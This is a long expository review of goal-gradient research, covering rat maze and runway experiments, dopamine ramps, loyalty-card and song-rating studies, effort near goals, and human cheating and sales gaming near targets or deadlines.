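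Rats given massed trials don't always speed up all the way to the food either. Gerjuoy and Schroeder (1964), in *Running-Speed Goal Gradient With Massed Training*, ran 16 rats back and forth in a 4-foot runway and found that they were fastest in the middle. This is probably because a rat has to brake before it can stop at the end, and 4 feet leaves little room for anything but accelerating and braking. An experimenter who looked only at the last foot could mistake this slowing for reluctance to finish.

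*Reward magnitude shifts* compared rats with different histories of large and small rewards. When both groups received the large reward, the rats that had received it before returned to full speed sooner. The groups left the start equally fast and differed most in the goal box, so a rat's learned expectations may affect its speed more near the food than far from it.

### How far back a reward reaches

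Hull assumed his gradient. Later researchers measured one, using time instead of distance. Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, placed thirsty rats in front of a wall with 20 holes. Poking one particular hole produced a drop of water, provided that a set interval had passed since the last drop. For each poke, the researchers recorded how long before the water it came and whether the rat poked the same hole again during the next interval. A poke that the water had strengthened should recur more often. The results followed the formula

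influence = c·e^(−λt) + b,

where t is the number of seconds between the poke and the water, c is the extra influence of an immediate reward, λ is the rate at which that influence fades, and b is the chance that the rat repeats the poke anyway. There were eight rats from each of two strains, one of which serves as an animal model of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The last three columns apply the formula to the fitted values.

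| Strain | c | λ per second | b | Influence at 0 s | At 1 s | At 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD model | 0.506 | 3.89 | 0.111 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Control | 0.528 | 0.95 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Water strengthened the poke just before it about equally in both strains. Its effect on pokes one second earlier had almost disappeared in the ADHD model but was still substantial in the controls. The size of this difference depends on the method. The values above come from fitting each rat separately, which gives an influence that fades four times as fast in the ADHD model. When Johansen and colleagues pooled the rats of each strain, λ was 0.63 and 0.38, a ratio of less than two. They also note that rats in other experiments have learned new responses with delays of up to 30 seconds, so the 20 competing holes probably shortened these gradients.

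In this experiment, the reward was fixed and the delay between a response and the reward varied. The formula measures how much credit an earlier action receives when the water arrives. For the control rats, the fading part of the formula corresponds to multiplying by about 0.39 for each second. This resembles discounting, but a discount factor measures how much a future reward is worth now. A rat could want water that is a minute away and still fail to learn which of its actions produced it.

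Delay can matter even when the distance doesn't change. Hamilton (1929), as recounted by Maier and Schneirla, made rats wait for food after they reached the end of a maze. A one-minute wait roughly doubled their errors, the trials they needed and their running time. Waits of three, five and seven minutes made little further difference. Performance worsened sharply at first and then levelled off, which matches the general shape of the measured gradient, although the time scale is much longer.

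### Responses that come too early

Hull also thought that animals begin parts of their response to a goal before they reach it. UTEP's *Clark Hull* gives the example of a rat that starts to chew or salivate on its way to the food. This is harmless, but a rat that turns too early in a maze can run into a wall.

Spragg (1933), in *Anticipation as a Factor in Maze Errors*, tested for such turns using a maze with eight similar junctions. The correct path went right at the first seven and left at the last, which led directly to food. If rats were repeating their previous turn, their errors should cluster at the eighth junction. If they were anticipating the turn that led to food, their errors should cluster at the seventh. In a later maze, Spragg (1934) moved the left turn to the fifth junction, so that it no longer led directly to food. The table shows the errors at each junction, over 100 trials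 with four rats in the first maze and over 50 trials in the second.

| Junction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at 8, leading to food | 43 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 33 | 102 | 218 | 104 |
| Left turn at 5, not leading to food | 37 | 39 | 48 | 102 | 89 | 14 | 9 | 19 |

In the first maze, the rats made the most errors at the seventh junction, one junction before the food. Practice removed most of the errors elsewhere. Total errors fell from 42 in the first five trials to 15 in the last five, but 12 of those 15 were at the seventh junction. From about the fiftieth trial, the rats turned left there about 70% of the time. Some ran into the blind alley so fast that they hit their noses on the glass at the end.

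Spragg took this as support for the pattern that Hull's gradient describes. The errors in the second maze suggest a different explanation, because they again peaked just before the left turn, although the food was still three junctions beyond it. Maier and Schneirla conclude that rats learn an unusual turn early and then make it too soon because the junctions feel alike. In most mazes the unusual turn is also the one that leads to the food, so the goal appears to cause the errors. The behavior of one of Spragg's rats supports this explanation. It had apparently solved the first maze but began making errors as soon as Spragg rotated the maze by 90 degrees, so it must have been using something in the room to tell where it was.

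Spence and Shipley (1934) found that rats at first learned to avoid the blind alleys nearest the food soonest, but with practice made more errors near the food. This is a further difficulty for Hull, because the same gradient would have to explain both why rats learn the end of the maze fastest and why they get worse there. In any case, the rats had nothing to gain from turning early, because the food was fixed, only their position varied, and each mistake delayed eating. Their behavior is closer to a mistake about how far along they were than to a strategy for getting more reward.

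### When the goal also repels

Measuring how hard a rat pulls on a harness avoids the problem that rats slow down before they reach food. In *Gradients of Approach and Avoidance Responses and Their Relation to Level of Motivation*, Judson Brown (1948) stopped harnessed rats at different points in an alley and measured their pull. Some had learned to expect food at the end, and others had learned to expect a shock. Hungry rats pulled harder toward the food when they were closer to it. Rats avoiding the shock also pulled harder when they were closer to it, and their pull fell off much more steeply with distance. In each comparison the food or shock stayed the same and the distance varied.

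Neal Miller used this difference in steepness to explain why an animal stops partway when one place offers both food and shock. In an invented example, a rat d feet from the food is pulled toward it with strength 10 − d and pushed away with strength 16 − 3d. The two are equal at 3 feet. The rat advances when it is farther away, because the pull is stronger there, and retreats when it is closer, so it settles around 3 feet from the food. If greater hunger raises the pull by 2 at every distance, the stopping point moves in to 2 feet. If a stronger shock instead raises the push by 4 at every distance, the stopping point moves out to 5 feet.

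The rat stops partway only if the push away from the food changes more steeply with distance than the pull toward it. If the slopes were swapped, a rat closer than 3 feet would run on to the food and a rat farther away would never approach. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* (2026), which applies the theory to people playing a game, notes that the conflict often makes them move back and forth around the crossing point.

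This would look like hovering, but the rat gets no reward for standing there, since the food and the shock are both at the goal. An experimenter can test whether fear stops the rat by turning off the shock until the rat no longer expects it. If the rat then goes on to the food, fear was holding it back. An agent that stalls because it is rewarded for being near the goal would stay where it is after the same change.

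An experiment with mice shows why an animal's position is worth recording along with its success. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (2021) describes an experiment in which hungry mice entered a chamber where the food lay on an electrified floor. Without current, they quickly went in and ate. Currents of 0.12 and 0.7 milliamps reduced eating by similar amounts, but maps of where the mice spent their time looked very different. The experimenters varied only the current and kept the food the same.

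### Handling the token instead of delivering it

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially for shows and advertisements, described animals that learned a task and then got worse at it with practice in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). A raccoon had to put coins in a metal box to receive food. It managed one coin with some hesitation. With two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together, dipping them into the box and pulling them out again. Pigs that had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank began well, but over weeks or months they started to drop the coins, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually needed about ten minutes to move four coins 6 feet, and it didn't get enough to eat in a day.

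The reward was fixed and came only after delivery. The handling delayed the food and brought no extra reward, so the animals weren't being rewarded for lingering. Making them hungrier made the behavior worse, so weak motivation doesn't explain it either. Breland and Breland call it *instinctive drift*, meaning that a trained action gives way to the species' natural way of getting food, such as rooting in pigs or rubbing and washing in raccoons. JoVE's *Instinctive drift* adds that the raccoon treated the coins as food because it had come to associate them with food.

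The trigger seems to have been the object itself and to have had little to do with its distance from the goal. About a fifth of the chickens that had learned to peck toy capsules off a slide began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. They almost never did this while the capsules sat still, but began when the capsules started rolling down the slide, as something alive might move. Breland and Breland chose their examples from years of practical work and ran no controlled comparisons, so the cases show that such failures happen but give little idea of how often. They also show that an animal can stall one simple step from its reward, even when taking that step would bring the reward at once and there is no benefit to waiting.

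### Food behind a barrier

Wolfgang Köhler, in *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), describes a dog that easily ran around a wire fence to reach food lying well beyond it. When he dropped the food just on the other side, the dog stayed where it was and pushed its nose against the wire.

The geometry makes this less surprising. Suppose a dog stands at the middle of a straight fence that ends 3 meters to either side. If the food is 4 meters beyond the fence, the dog must walk 3 + 5 = 8 meters to reach it. At the end of the fence, the dog is 5 meters from the food, only 1 meter farther than when it started. If the food is right against the fence, the walk is just 6 meters, but the first half takes the dog from almost touching the food to 3 meters away. The shorter walk therefore requires a larger initial increase in distance from the food. An agent rewarded for being close to its goal faces the same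 local optimum.

In Köhler's second case, the food was the same but closer to the dog in a straight line. With a straight fence, the walk to the food would also have been shorter, which would have raised the expected value slightly, so a dog that weighed the whole trip should have found the near food easier to get. But this evidence comes from one dog, and the smell was also stronger up close. Köhler thought that the nearness and the smell together held the dog's attention.

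In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Applied to Some "Field-Force" Problems in the Behavior of Young Children*, Hull (1938) extended the goal gradient to problems involving children and barriers. In a 1934 paper, he had similarly predicted that rats would find a blind alley pointing toward food more attractive, and harder to give up, the closer it was to the food in a straight line. Dashiell, and also Tolman and Honzik, had reported that rats prefer alleys pointing toward food.

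A pull toward the food is hard to separate from anticipation of the final turn. Buel (1934) placed the food straight ahead and varied only whether the last turn was to the left or the right. Maier and Schneirla report that the rats erred in the direction of the last turn, which a pull toward the food can't explain. Yoshioka (1933) found that rats choosing between two sides of a diamond-shaped maze didn't favor the side where the food was. The evidence for a straight-line pull is therefore weak for rats in enclosed mazes. Köhler's dog could see and smell its food through the wire, which makes a pull more plausible in its case.

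### Dopamine during the approach

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that plays a large role in learning from rewards. *Prolonged Dopamine Signalling in Striatum Signals Proximity and Value of Distant Rewards* (Howe et al., 2013) found that dopamine levels rose gradually as rats ran through a maze toward food, and that the rise depended on the reward's distance and size. Neuroscientists call such a rise a *dopamine ramp* and disagree about what it represents.

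One possibility is that dopamine signals value, meaning the discounted reward the animal expects from where it is. Since that value rises on the way to a fixed reward, a value signal would ramp too. The main alternative is a *reward prediction error*, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected:

error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state.

The prediction error has the same form as the task's own reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with value as the potential. A value signal would therefore behave like a reward for nearness to the goal, and a prediction error like a reward for progress toward it.

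A ramp could reflect either value or prediction error. Value is the simpler explanation, because once an animal has learned the route, each step goes as expected and the error is zero all the way to the food. But errors can also ramp if the animal's value estimates rise too steeply. Suppose it values three successive places at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. The errors on the two steps are 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.36. Learning would normally correct such estimates, but an animal that is unsure of its position may keep producing new errors as it gets better information.

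Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales*, tested whether dopamine signals value or prediction error by suddenly moving mice forward in a virtual corridor. A value signal should jump to a higher level and stay there, but the researchers saw a brief burst, as a prediction error would produce. The food stayed the same, while the jump changed both the distance to it and the expected value.

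In *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release*, Goedhoop, Arbab and Willuhn (2023) showed rats a light for 5 seconds. Afterward, 12 rats received a food pellet without having to do anything, while the other 13 had to press a lever that appeared to get the same pellet. Dopamine rose equally in both groups when the light came on, but only the rats that would have to press kept a high level until the light went off. Neither account easily explains this difference. If dopamine simply followed value, the free pellet should have sustained it at least as well, since that pellet came slightly sooner and required no work.

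The researchers then varied the expected value directly by giving the pellet on only half the trials. The sustained signal didn't change, which is also hard to explain by value alone. Extending the light to 10 seconds made the signal last longer. Making the timing of rewards more predictable weakened it, which fits theories based on uncertainty. Goedhoop and colleagues conclude that the early rise is a prediction error and that the sustained part reflects preparation for an action that will bring food.

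The signal they recorded was closer to a plateau than a steady climb, and their rats were waiting for a lever instead of travelling. The result is therefore better evidence about preparing to act than about physical nearness, and the ramps that other researchers have recorded in mazes and corridors may have a different cause.

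## Experiments on customers and paid effort

A loyalty program gives customers a fixed reward after a set number of purchases, so researchers can measure closeness to the reward by the purchases left and effort by the days between purchases. Jang, Urminsky and Goswami (2023), in *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve*, write that earlier laboratory attempts to adapt the rat experiments to people found no goal gradient when participants walked toward food or money, or pulled on an apparatus to smoke a cigarette.

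### The café stamp card

In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) enrolled customers of a university café in a program that gave a free coffee after ten purchases. Customers got one stamp per visit, and serial numbers on the stamps let the researchers track when each coffee was bought. The researchers collected 949 completed cards, covering almost 10,000 purchases.

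The average gap between purchases fell by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the start of the card to the end. If every gap had been as long as the first, the average card would have taken 29.4 days to fill instead of 24.6. Kivetz and colleagues estimate that members bought about two extra coffees a month to earn a free one.

They also modeled the chance that a customer would buy on a given day, adjusting for the time since the last purchase, the day of the week, the academic calendar and the café's overall sales. The chance rose as the card filled, but more and more slowly. This differs from the learning curve Hull assumed for rats, which is steepest next to the food.

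### Whether fast buyers explain the result

The average gap between purchases can shrink even if nobody speeds up. Suppose half the customers buy every two days and fill their cards, while the other half buy every six days and give up after five stamps. The average gap is then four days at the start of the card and two at the end.

Kivetz and colleagues avoided this problem by using only completed cards in the main analysis, so the same cards contributed to every gap. But customers whose buying slows down are less likely to finish a card, so completed cards may overrepresent people who happened to speed up.

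The researchers gave 42 customers control cards that looked normal but earned no coffee. These customers received $20 in total for taking part, however many coffees they bought. Research assistants also bought back 73 unfinished cards from ordinary members, for $4 each and a 1% chance of winning $100.

| Cards analyzed | Reward for ten stamps | Pace as stamps accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and redeemed | Free coffee | Faster |
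| Control, at least three stamps | None | Slower |
| Control, all ten stamps | None | Slower |
| Bought back, up to the last purchase | Free coffee | No steady change |
| Bought back, including the days after the last purchase | Free coffee | Slower |

The completed control cards are the best evidence against the objection, because they went through the same selection as the redeemed cards, yet their holders slowed down. There were at most 42 of these customers, though, and they knew the café was studying their buying habits.

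The bought-back cards suggest that the 20% figure overstates the average effect across everyone who took a card. Kivetz and colleagues plausibly think that the members who sold them back cared less about the reward, but an average over finished cards still leaves out the people the program affected least.

The researchers also let the model sort customers into groups, each with its own pace and acceleration. One group, with 58% of customers, clearly sped up. Another 29% showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant, and the remaining 13% barely changed.

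The most convincing evidence comes from 110 members who filled two cards. On the first card, their estimated gap between purchases fell from 3.2 days to 2.1. After the free coffee, it went back up to 3.1 days, and then they sped up again. The customers were the same on both cards, so a change in who was buying can't explain this pattern. A growing coffee habit doesn't explain it either, since a habit should have carried over to the second card. These members sped up by about a third on their first card, more than the average customer, probably because people who come back for a second card want the reward more.

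### Free stamps at the start

Discounting alone could make customers buy faster as the free coffee gets closer. Jang and colleagues argue that research on goal gradients has generally confused this effect with the appeal of completing a goal. When they separated the date people completed a goal from the date they received the money, both influenced people's choices.

Kivetz and colleagues tried to separate the effects by changing how far along customers appeared to be. They randomly gave 108 café customers either an empty 10-stamp card or a 12-stamp card with two stamps already on it. Both groups needed ten more purchases. The researchers' model assumes that motivation depends on the share of the original distance that remains,

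d = (stamps required − stamps collected) / stamps required,

which starts at 1 for the empty card and 10/12, or 0.83, for the other. Customers with the free stamps took 12.7 days on average to make the ten purchases, compared with 15.6 days for the others. Discounting doesn't predict this difference, because the free stamps didn't bring the coffee any closer.

The effect is surprisingly large for this model. With the same number of purchases left, the two cards differ in d by an average of about 0.09. In the main study, d fell by 0.8 from the first gap between purchases to the last, and the gap shrank by 20%. If the relationship were linear, the free stamps should have saved about 2% of the time, but they saved 19%. A curved relationship would reduce this discrepancy but not remove it. Perhaps the stamps also worked in another way, for example as a gift. The estimate is also imprecise, because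 the reported test statistic implies a 95% range from almost no saving to nearly six days.

Kivetz and colleagues separately tested whether people treat free stamps as an investment they don't want to waste. They asked 118 train travelers to imagine losing a pizza-restaurant card. Travelers who imagined having paid for the two stamps on the card felt worse (2.1 on a 7-point scale) than those who imagined getting them free (1.7). Those with free stamps felt no worse than travelers whose card had no stamps. This counts against the investment explanation, although imagining the loss of a card is very different from buying coffee.

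Completion times also can't show whether free stamps lead more people to finish a card. *The Endowed Progress Effect* (Nunes and Drèze, 2006) tested this with 300 cards handed out at a car wash. Half the cards required eight stamps for a free wash, and the other half required ten but came with two already stamped, so every customer had to buy eight washes. Of the customers with the head start, 34% completed the card, compared with 19% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 5 to 25 percentage points. These rates include customers who gave up, so they avoid the bias from studying only finished cards.

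### Rating songs for a gift certificate

Kivetz and colleagues also analyzed data from a website that gave members a $25 Amazon certificate for every 51 songs they rated. Rating a song took about four minutes and involved roughly 50 scales, so earning a certificate took more than three hours. Members could stop at any time and come back later.

As members got closer to a certificate, they visited more often and rated more songs per visit. The researchers had to allow for the last visit being shorter because it ended at the goal. Someone who had rated 45 songs, for example, could rate only six more toward that certificate. Among 34 members who earned two certificates over several visits each, members rated an average of 24 songs on the last visit before the first certificate and 16 on the first visit toward the second. If members had only become quicker with practice, the number shouldn't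 have dropped.

The data on when people stopped are useful because they include certificates that nobody finished. Members started work on 371 certificates and earned 262. From the reported counts, one can work out how often they ended a visit at three points:

| Point in the task | Visits ended there | Share of the times members reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Just after earning a certificate | 80 | 31% |
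| One song into a certificate | 41 | 11% |
| One song short of a certificate | 1 | 0.4% |

Hardly anyone stopped at 50 songs, one short of the goal. This is the opposite of hovering, and it makes sense because the site paid nothing for rating 50 songs.

### Other programs and larger datasets

A golf course in southern California gave its customers one free round for every ten they played. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006), a year of data showed that only a small fraction of customers played more often when they were about to earn a free round, and these were infrequent players. The most frequent players didn't change how often they played. *Do Frequency Reward Programs Create Switching Costs?* (Hartmann and Viard, 2007) reports that frequent customers earned more than 80% of the rewards and made more than two-thirds of the purchases. An increase in play among the other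 customers as they neared a reward would therefore have had little effect on the course's sales.

Discounting can explain why frequent and infrequent customers differ. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the value of a free round by 0.995. For someone who plays every four days, the free round is worth 83% of its full value when it is nine rounds away and 98% when it is one round away. For someone who plays every 40 days, its value rises from 16% to 82% over the same stretch. Only the infrequent player has much more reason to play as the reward gets closer.

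This explanation fits the café less well, because its customers bought coffee every two or three days, about as often as the heavy golfers played, yet they sped up. An extra coffee is cheap and takes a few minutes, while an extra round of golf takes hours, so heavy golfers may not have had time to play more. Whatever the reason, the café's 20% shouldn't be used as a general estimate for loyalty programs.

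The drop after a reward isn't universal either. In a program described by BI Norwegian Business School, members bought more often than usual, and tended to spend more each time, both before and after they redeemed points. They could redeem part of their balance, so claiming a reward didn't send them back to zero as it did at the café. Dorotic and Verhoef (2014) also note that the pressure to reach a threshold is negligible for customers who already have enough points or have far too few.

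Customers may also react badly to missing a goal. *When Customer Loyalty Programs Backfire*, in strategy+business, describes a hotel chain's field experiment in which 27% of customers reached a low spending goal and 21% reached a high one. Those who earned the reward tended to spend more on later bookings than a control group, while failing to earn it had a negative effect. *Enduring Effects of Goal Achievement and Failure Within Customer Loyalty Programs* reports that failure affected the highest-status customers most. Because customers don't reach or miss a spending goal at random, the reliability of these comparisons depends on how well the analysis adjusts for differences between those who succeeded and those who failed.

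Jang and colleagues review evidence that people can also lose money by favoring a goal because it is close. People who have almost finished a task prefer to stay with it rather than switch to one that pays more. Debtors tend to pay down the credit card they have nearly paid off, even when paying another would save them interest.

### Low effort in the middle

Bonezzi, Brendl and De Angelis (2011) proposed that effort can be high at the start and end of a task and low in the middle. Kellogg Insight's *mastering motivation* explains their idea as a change in how people judge their progress, early on by what they have done and later by what is left.

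Suppose someone works through a series of nine essays. As a share of the essays done so far, the first essay is all of the work, the fifth is one-fifth and the ninth is one-ninth. As a share of the essays left, the first is one-ninth, the fifth is one-fifth and the ninth is all of the work. Someone who used the first measure in the first half and the second measure in the second half would see the value of each essay fall from 1 to one-fifth and then rise back to 1.

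In one experiment, volunteers proofread nine essays in random order. Their effort was measured by the errors they found and the time they spent on each essay. One group saw a row of nine icons that lost an icon after each essay, and its performance improved toward the end. Another group saw a row that gained an icon after each essay, and its performance got worse, with a slight recovery near the end. A third group saw only which essay it was on and did worst in the middle of the task.

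In another experiment, volunteers made words from sets of letters for money, and they also seemed to try less in the middle. Mental fatigue could explain a decline, so the researchers also ran a test without a long task. They gave people $15 and asked them to donate some of it to a charity. People gave more when they heard that the charity was close to its fundraising goal than when it was halfway there or just starting. When they heard only how much it had already collected, they gave more at the start. Fatigue can't explain either pattern, because the donors made only one decision. The donation results support the idea that the effect of closeness depends on whether people measure from the start or from the goal, though they don't show a dip in the middle.

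### Slowing down before a minimum goal

In the evidence so far, effort has mostly increased as the goal got closer. But Zhang, Leng and Shenhav (2024), in *Make or break*, found that people slowed down as they approached a goal in a mental task. In this task, known as the Stroop task, participants saw color names printed in colored ink and had to press the key for the ink color, ignoring the word. This is hard when the two conflict, as when "red" appears in blue.

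Participants had eight seconds to give as many correct answers as they liked. They needed five correct answers to earn anything in easy intervals and eight in hard ones. Once they reached the minimum, they were paid for every correct answer, including the earlier ones. A counter on the screen showed their progress. In an easy interval, the fifth correct answer raised the payment from zero to five units, while the sixth added only one.

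The analysis covered 38 people in the first experiment and 78 in the second. Participants reached the minimum in about 95% of easy intervals and 75% of hard ones. The higher minimum made them work harder. In the second experiment, they gave at least 8 correct answers in 73.4% of hard intervals and 66.9% of easy ones, although each answer paid the same. Multiplying the payment by ten had a smaller effect, raising the share of intervals with at least 8 correct answers from 68.7% to 71.6%.

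To study closeness to the minimum, Zhang and colleagues looked only at intervals in which people reached it. Participants sped up for about two answers and then gradually slowed down. In the first experiment, accuracy fell near the minimum only in hard intervals. In the second, it fell in both kinds, and more steeply in the hard ones. After people passed the minimum, they answered faster and more accurately than before.

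Zhang and colleagues found the recovery in speed with a model that adjusted for how far into the interval each answer came. When they plotted answers by their distance from the minimum, the slowing continued beyond it. The comparison also has a problem similar to the one with fast buyers. Someone who answers quickly and correctly reaches the minimum early and has time for many more answers, so most of the answers after the goal come from the best intervals. Adjusting for differences between people wouldn't remove differences between one person's good and bad intervals.

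Fatigue may account for part of the decline before the goal. The minimum is five correct answers in an easy interval and eight in a hard one, so people nearing a hard minimum have already done more work. Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule out fatigue as the reason accuracy fell more steeply in hard intervals, but they don't think it explains the general slowing. Comparing the fifth correct answer in the two kinds of interval would help test this. That answer reaches the minimum in an easy interval but is three short of it in a hard one, so if fatigue were the only cause, people should be equally slow to give it in both.

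Zhang and colleagues suggest that people became more cautious, or that they first underestimated their chance of success and later overestimated it. The second idea fits other research reviewed in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, where people eased off because they thought they had made enough progress. Caution could explain slower answers with unchanged accuracy, as in the first experiment's easy intervals, but not why people in the second experiment became both slower and less accurate.

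### Speed and quality

The loyalty-card studies show that some customers buy more often as a fixed reward approaches. Buying a coffee isn't a task that can be done well or badly, so these studies can't show whether people do worse work near a goal. The proofreading experiment does provide evidence on this. People who watched the number of remaining essays shrink performed better toward the end. *Make or break* found a loss of accuracy, but people also answered more slowly, so the loss doesn't look like a result of rushing.

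The song-rating site would have been a good place to look for corner-cutting, because members could click through the 50 scales without listening. Kivetz and colleagues counted the songs but did not assess how carefully members rated them, so a member who rushed through the last ten songs looks the same in their data as one who worked harder.

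## Studies of honesty and standards near a target or an ending

Being near a target might lead people to lie or cut corners, and so might being near an ending. The two often occur together, as when a salesperson is just short of quota in the last week of a quarter. They can also occur separately. A student who needs nine words and has made eight is near a target even with six more rounds to play, while someone about to flip a coin for the last time is near an ending even if there is no total to reach.

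### Falling one word short

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make as many words as they could from seven letters, with different letters each round. The students then checked their own work with Scrabble dictionaries and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine valid words. Only about one person in ten had reached that score in a pilot test.

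The researchers told some students only to do their best, gave others a goal of nine words per round, and gave a third group the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. Students in the paid group started with 14 one-dollar bills and returned whatever they hadn't earned. All the students put their word lists and their claims into separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. But each student had a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match claims to word lists without knowing any names.

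The last column of the table comes from combining the paper's averages and counts.

| Group | Students | Overstated at least once | False claims when one word short | False claims when two or more short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 15% (4 of 27 rounds) | About 2% |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 34% (10 of 29) | About 2% |
| Goal of nine words and $2 | 53 | 30.2% | 48% (16 of 33) | About 8% |

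The same pattern appeared within individuals, which suggests it didn't arise only because better players are less honest. In the two goal groups, 22 students overstated their performance in some rounds and admitted missing the goal in others. They averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the rounds they reported accurately.

Honest mistakes are a bigger worry, because a single miscounted or invalid word can produce a false nine only when a student has eight. Students in the do-your-best group had no reason to care about the number nine, so their false claims give a rough idea of how often this happened. They made such claims in 15% of the rounds in which they were one word short. They also understated their results about as often as they overstated them, whereas students with a goal erred mostly in their own favor. Some of these students may have left a doubtful ninth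 word on the list without looking it up, which is a lapse in standards but less serious than a deliberate lie.

The $2 payment seems to have mattered less than the goal. Students with a goal and no payment were more likely to overstate than students without a goal, and the further increase in the paid group was too small to rule out chance. The last column suggests that the money may have encouraged false claims from students who were farther from the goal, but only 16 students in the paid group overstated at all. Students were also reluctant to take money without a false claim to justify it, and only one did so, taking $1.

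Schweitzer and colleagues expected more lying near the goal because a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is more painful to admit. Their experiment can't separate these reasons, because the closer a student is to nine words, the smaller the lie needed to claim nine.

Later experiments have tested the effects of goals more than the effects of distance from them. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes an experiment with 159 students in which high goals led more people to cheat. Keith (2018), in *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, repeated and extended an American experiment of this kind and did not find the expected effect on cheating. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, found that goals for results encouraged unethical behavior most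 when they were difficult, while goals for learning reduced it without reducing performance. The type and difficulty of a goal seem to matter, which may be why the results vary.

The near-miss finding rests on 62 rounds in which students with a goal were one word short of it. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement from 2026, nevertheless presents it as a general warning to people who set exercise goals, and gives shaking a pedometer as an example of how people might cheat. The result is plausible, but it needs a larger replication that deliberately varies the distance from the goal.

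### Bunching just past a threshold

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely have a hidden word list to check claims against, so they look for *bunching*, an unusually large number of results just past a threshold. To measure it, they count the results in narrow bands, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and compare the curve's prediction near the threshold with the actual count there.

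Suppose the curve predicts that 100 salespeople will finish a quarter between 100% and 102% of quota, and 160 do, an excess of 60. If the bands just below quota hold about 60 fewer people than predicted, the extra people would probably have finished there otherwise. But the counts don't show how they reached quota. They might have worked harder, brought a sale forward from the next quarter or recorded a sale to a made-up customer.

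Marathon times show that bunching can come from real effort. Allen, Dechow, Pope and Wu (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined nearly ten million finishing times and found more than expected just under round numbers such as four hours. Race organizers record the times, so runners can't misreport them. Runners aimed for round numbers when planning their races and adjusted their effort near the finish. Explicit rewards, such as qualifying for another race, didn't explain the pattern, so a target can affect effort even when reaching it earns no explicit reward.

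A seasonal pattern in a firm's total revenue is, by itself, weak evidence that employees are manipulating the timing of sales. According to Steenburgh (2008), Paul Oyer (1998) found that firms' reported revenue tends to rise in the fourth quarter of the fiscal year and dip in the first quarter of the next. The dip could occur because salespeople or executives moved sales forward from the following year, or because they worked very hard before the deadline and then rested. Steenburgh analyzed individual salespeople's records at one firm and found that lump-sum bonuses mainly made them work harder, with little sign that they manipulated the timing of sales.

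### Moving deals and trainees between periods

Records of individual deals provide stronger evidence, because researchers can compare the price a salesperson agreed to with what that salesperson stood to gain from closing on that date. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) makes this comparison for a large seller of business software. According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), the data cover close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of around $350,000.

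The vendor paid an accelerating commission, in which the percentage rises with the salesperson's total for the quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019) gives a typical schedule, with 5% for sales of $500,000, 8% for $1 million and up to 25% for $8 million. Suppose the rate applies to the whole quarter's sales and a salesperson has two customers, each ready to spend $600,000. If the deals close in separate quarters, the salesperson earns 5% of each, or $60,000 in total. If both close in the same quarter, the salesperson earns 8% of $1.2 million, or $96,000. If the salesperson has to take 10% off one price to get that customer to sign early, the commission is still $91,200. The salesperson gains $31,200, and the vendor receives $60,000 less from its customers.

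Larkin calculated how much more or less each salesperson would have earned if a deal had closed one quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing benefited them, and this mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

A reader with 25 years in the industry objected to Kwak's article, saying that managers approve large discounts and press everyone to close deals at the end of a quarter. This could explain why discounts are common then, but it doesn't easily explain why they were larger when the individual salesperson had more to gain. Managers may have their own incentives, though. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) studied sales managers at 244 firms and estimated that the managers' interest in meeting their own quotas explained 13–15% of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

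The salespeople distorted the dates and prices of real software deals, without necessarily lying about whether a sale had happened. Other salespeople do lie, and in *How Salespeople Game the System*, Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025) list falsified data and fake customers among the common forms of gaming they found through interviews and earlier research.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied job-training agencies in a US federal program that rewarded them partly for the share of finished trainees who had jobs. The agencies could manipulate this measure mainly through the timing of their reports, because they could wait up to about 90 days after training ended before reporting a trainee as finished.

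In an invented example, an agency needs a job rate of 60% and has 100 people who have completed their training, of whom 57 have jobs. If it reports everyone, its rate is 57% and it misses the award. If it delays the reports on five unemployed trainees until the next year, its rate is 57 out of 95, or 60%, and it gets the award even though nobody else has found work. An agency that is already well above 60% has the opposite incentive, to report its unemployed trainees now so that they don't lower next year's rate. Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed their reports to raise their awards, and that this gaming made the training less effective.

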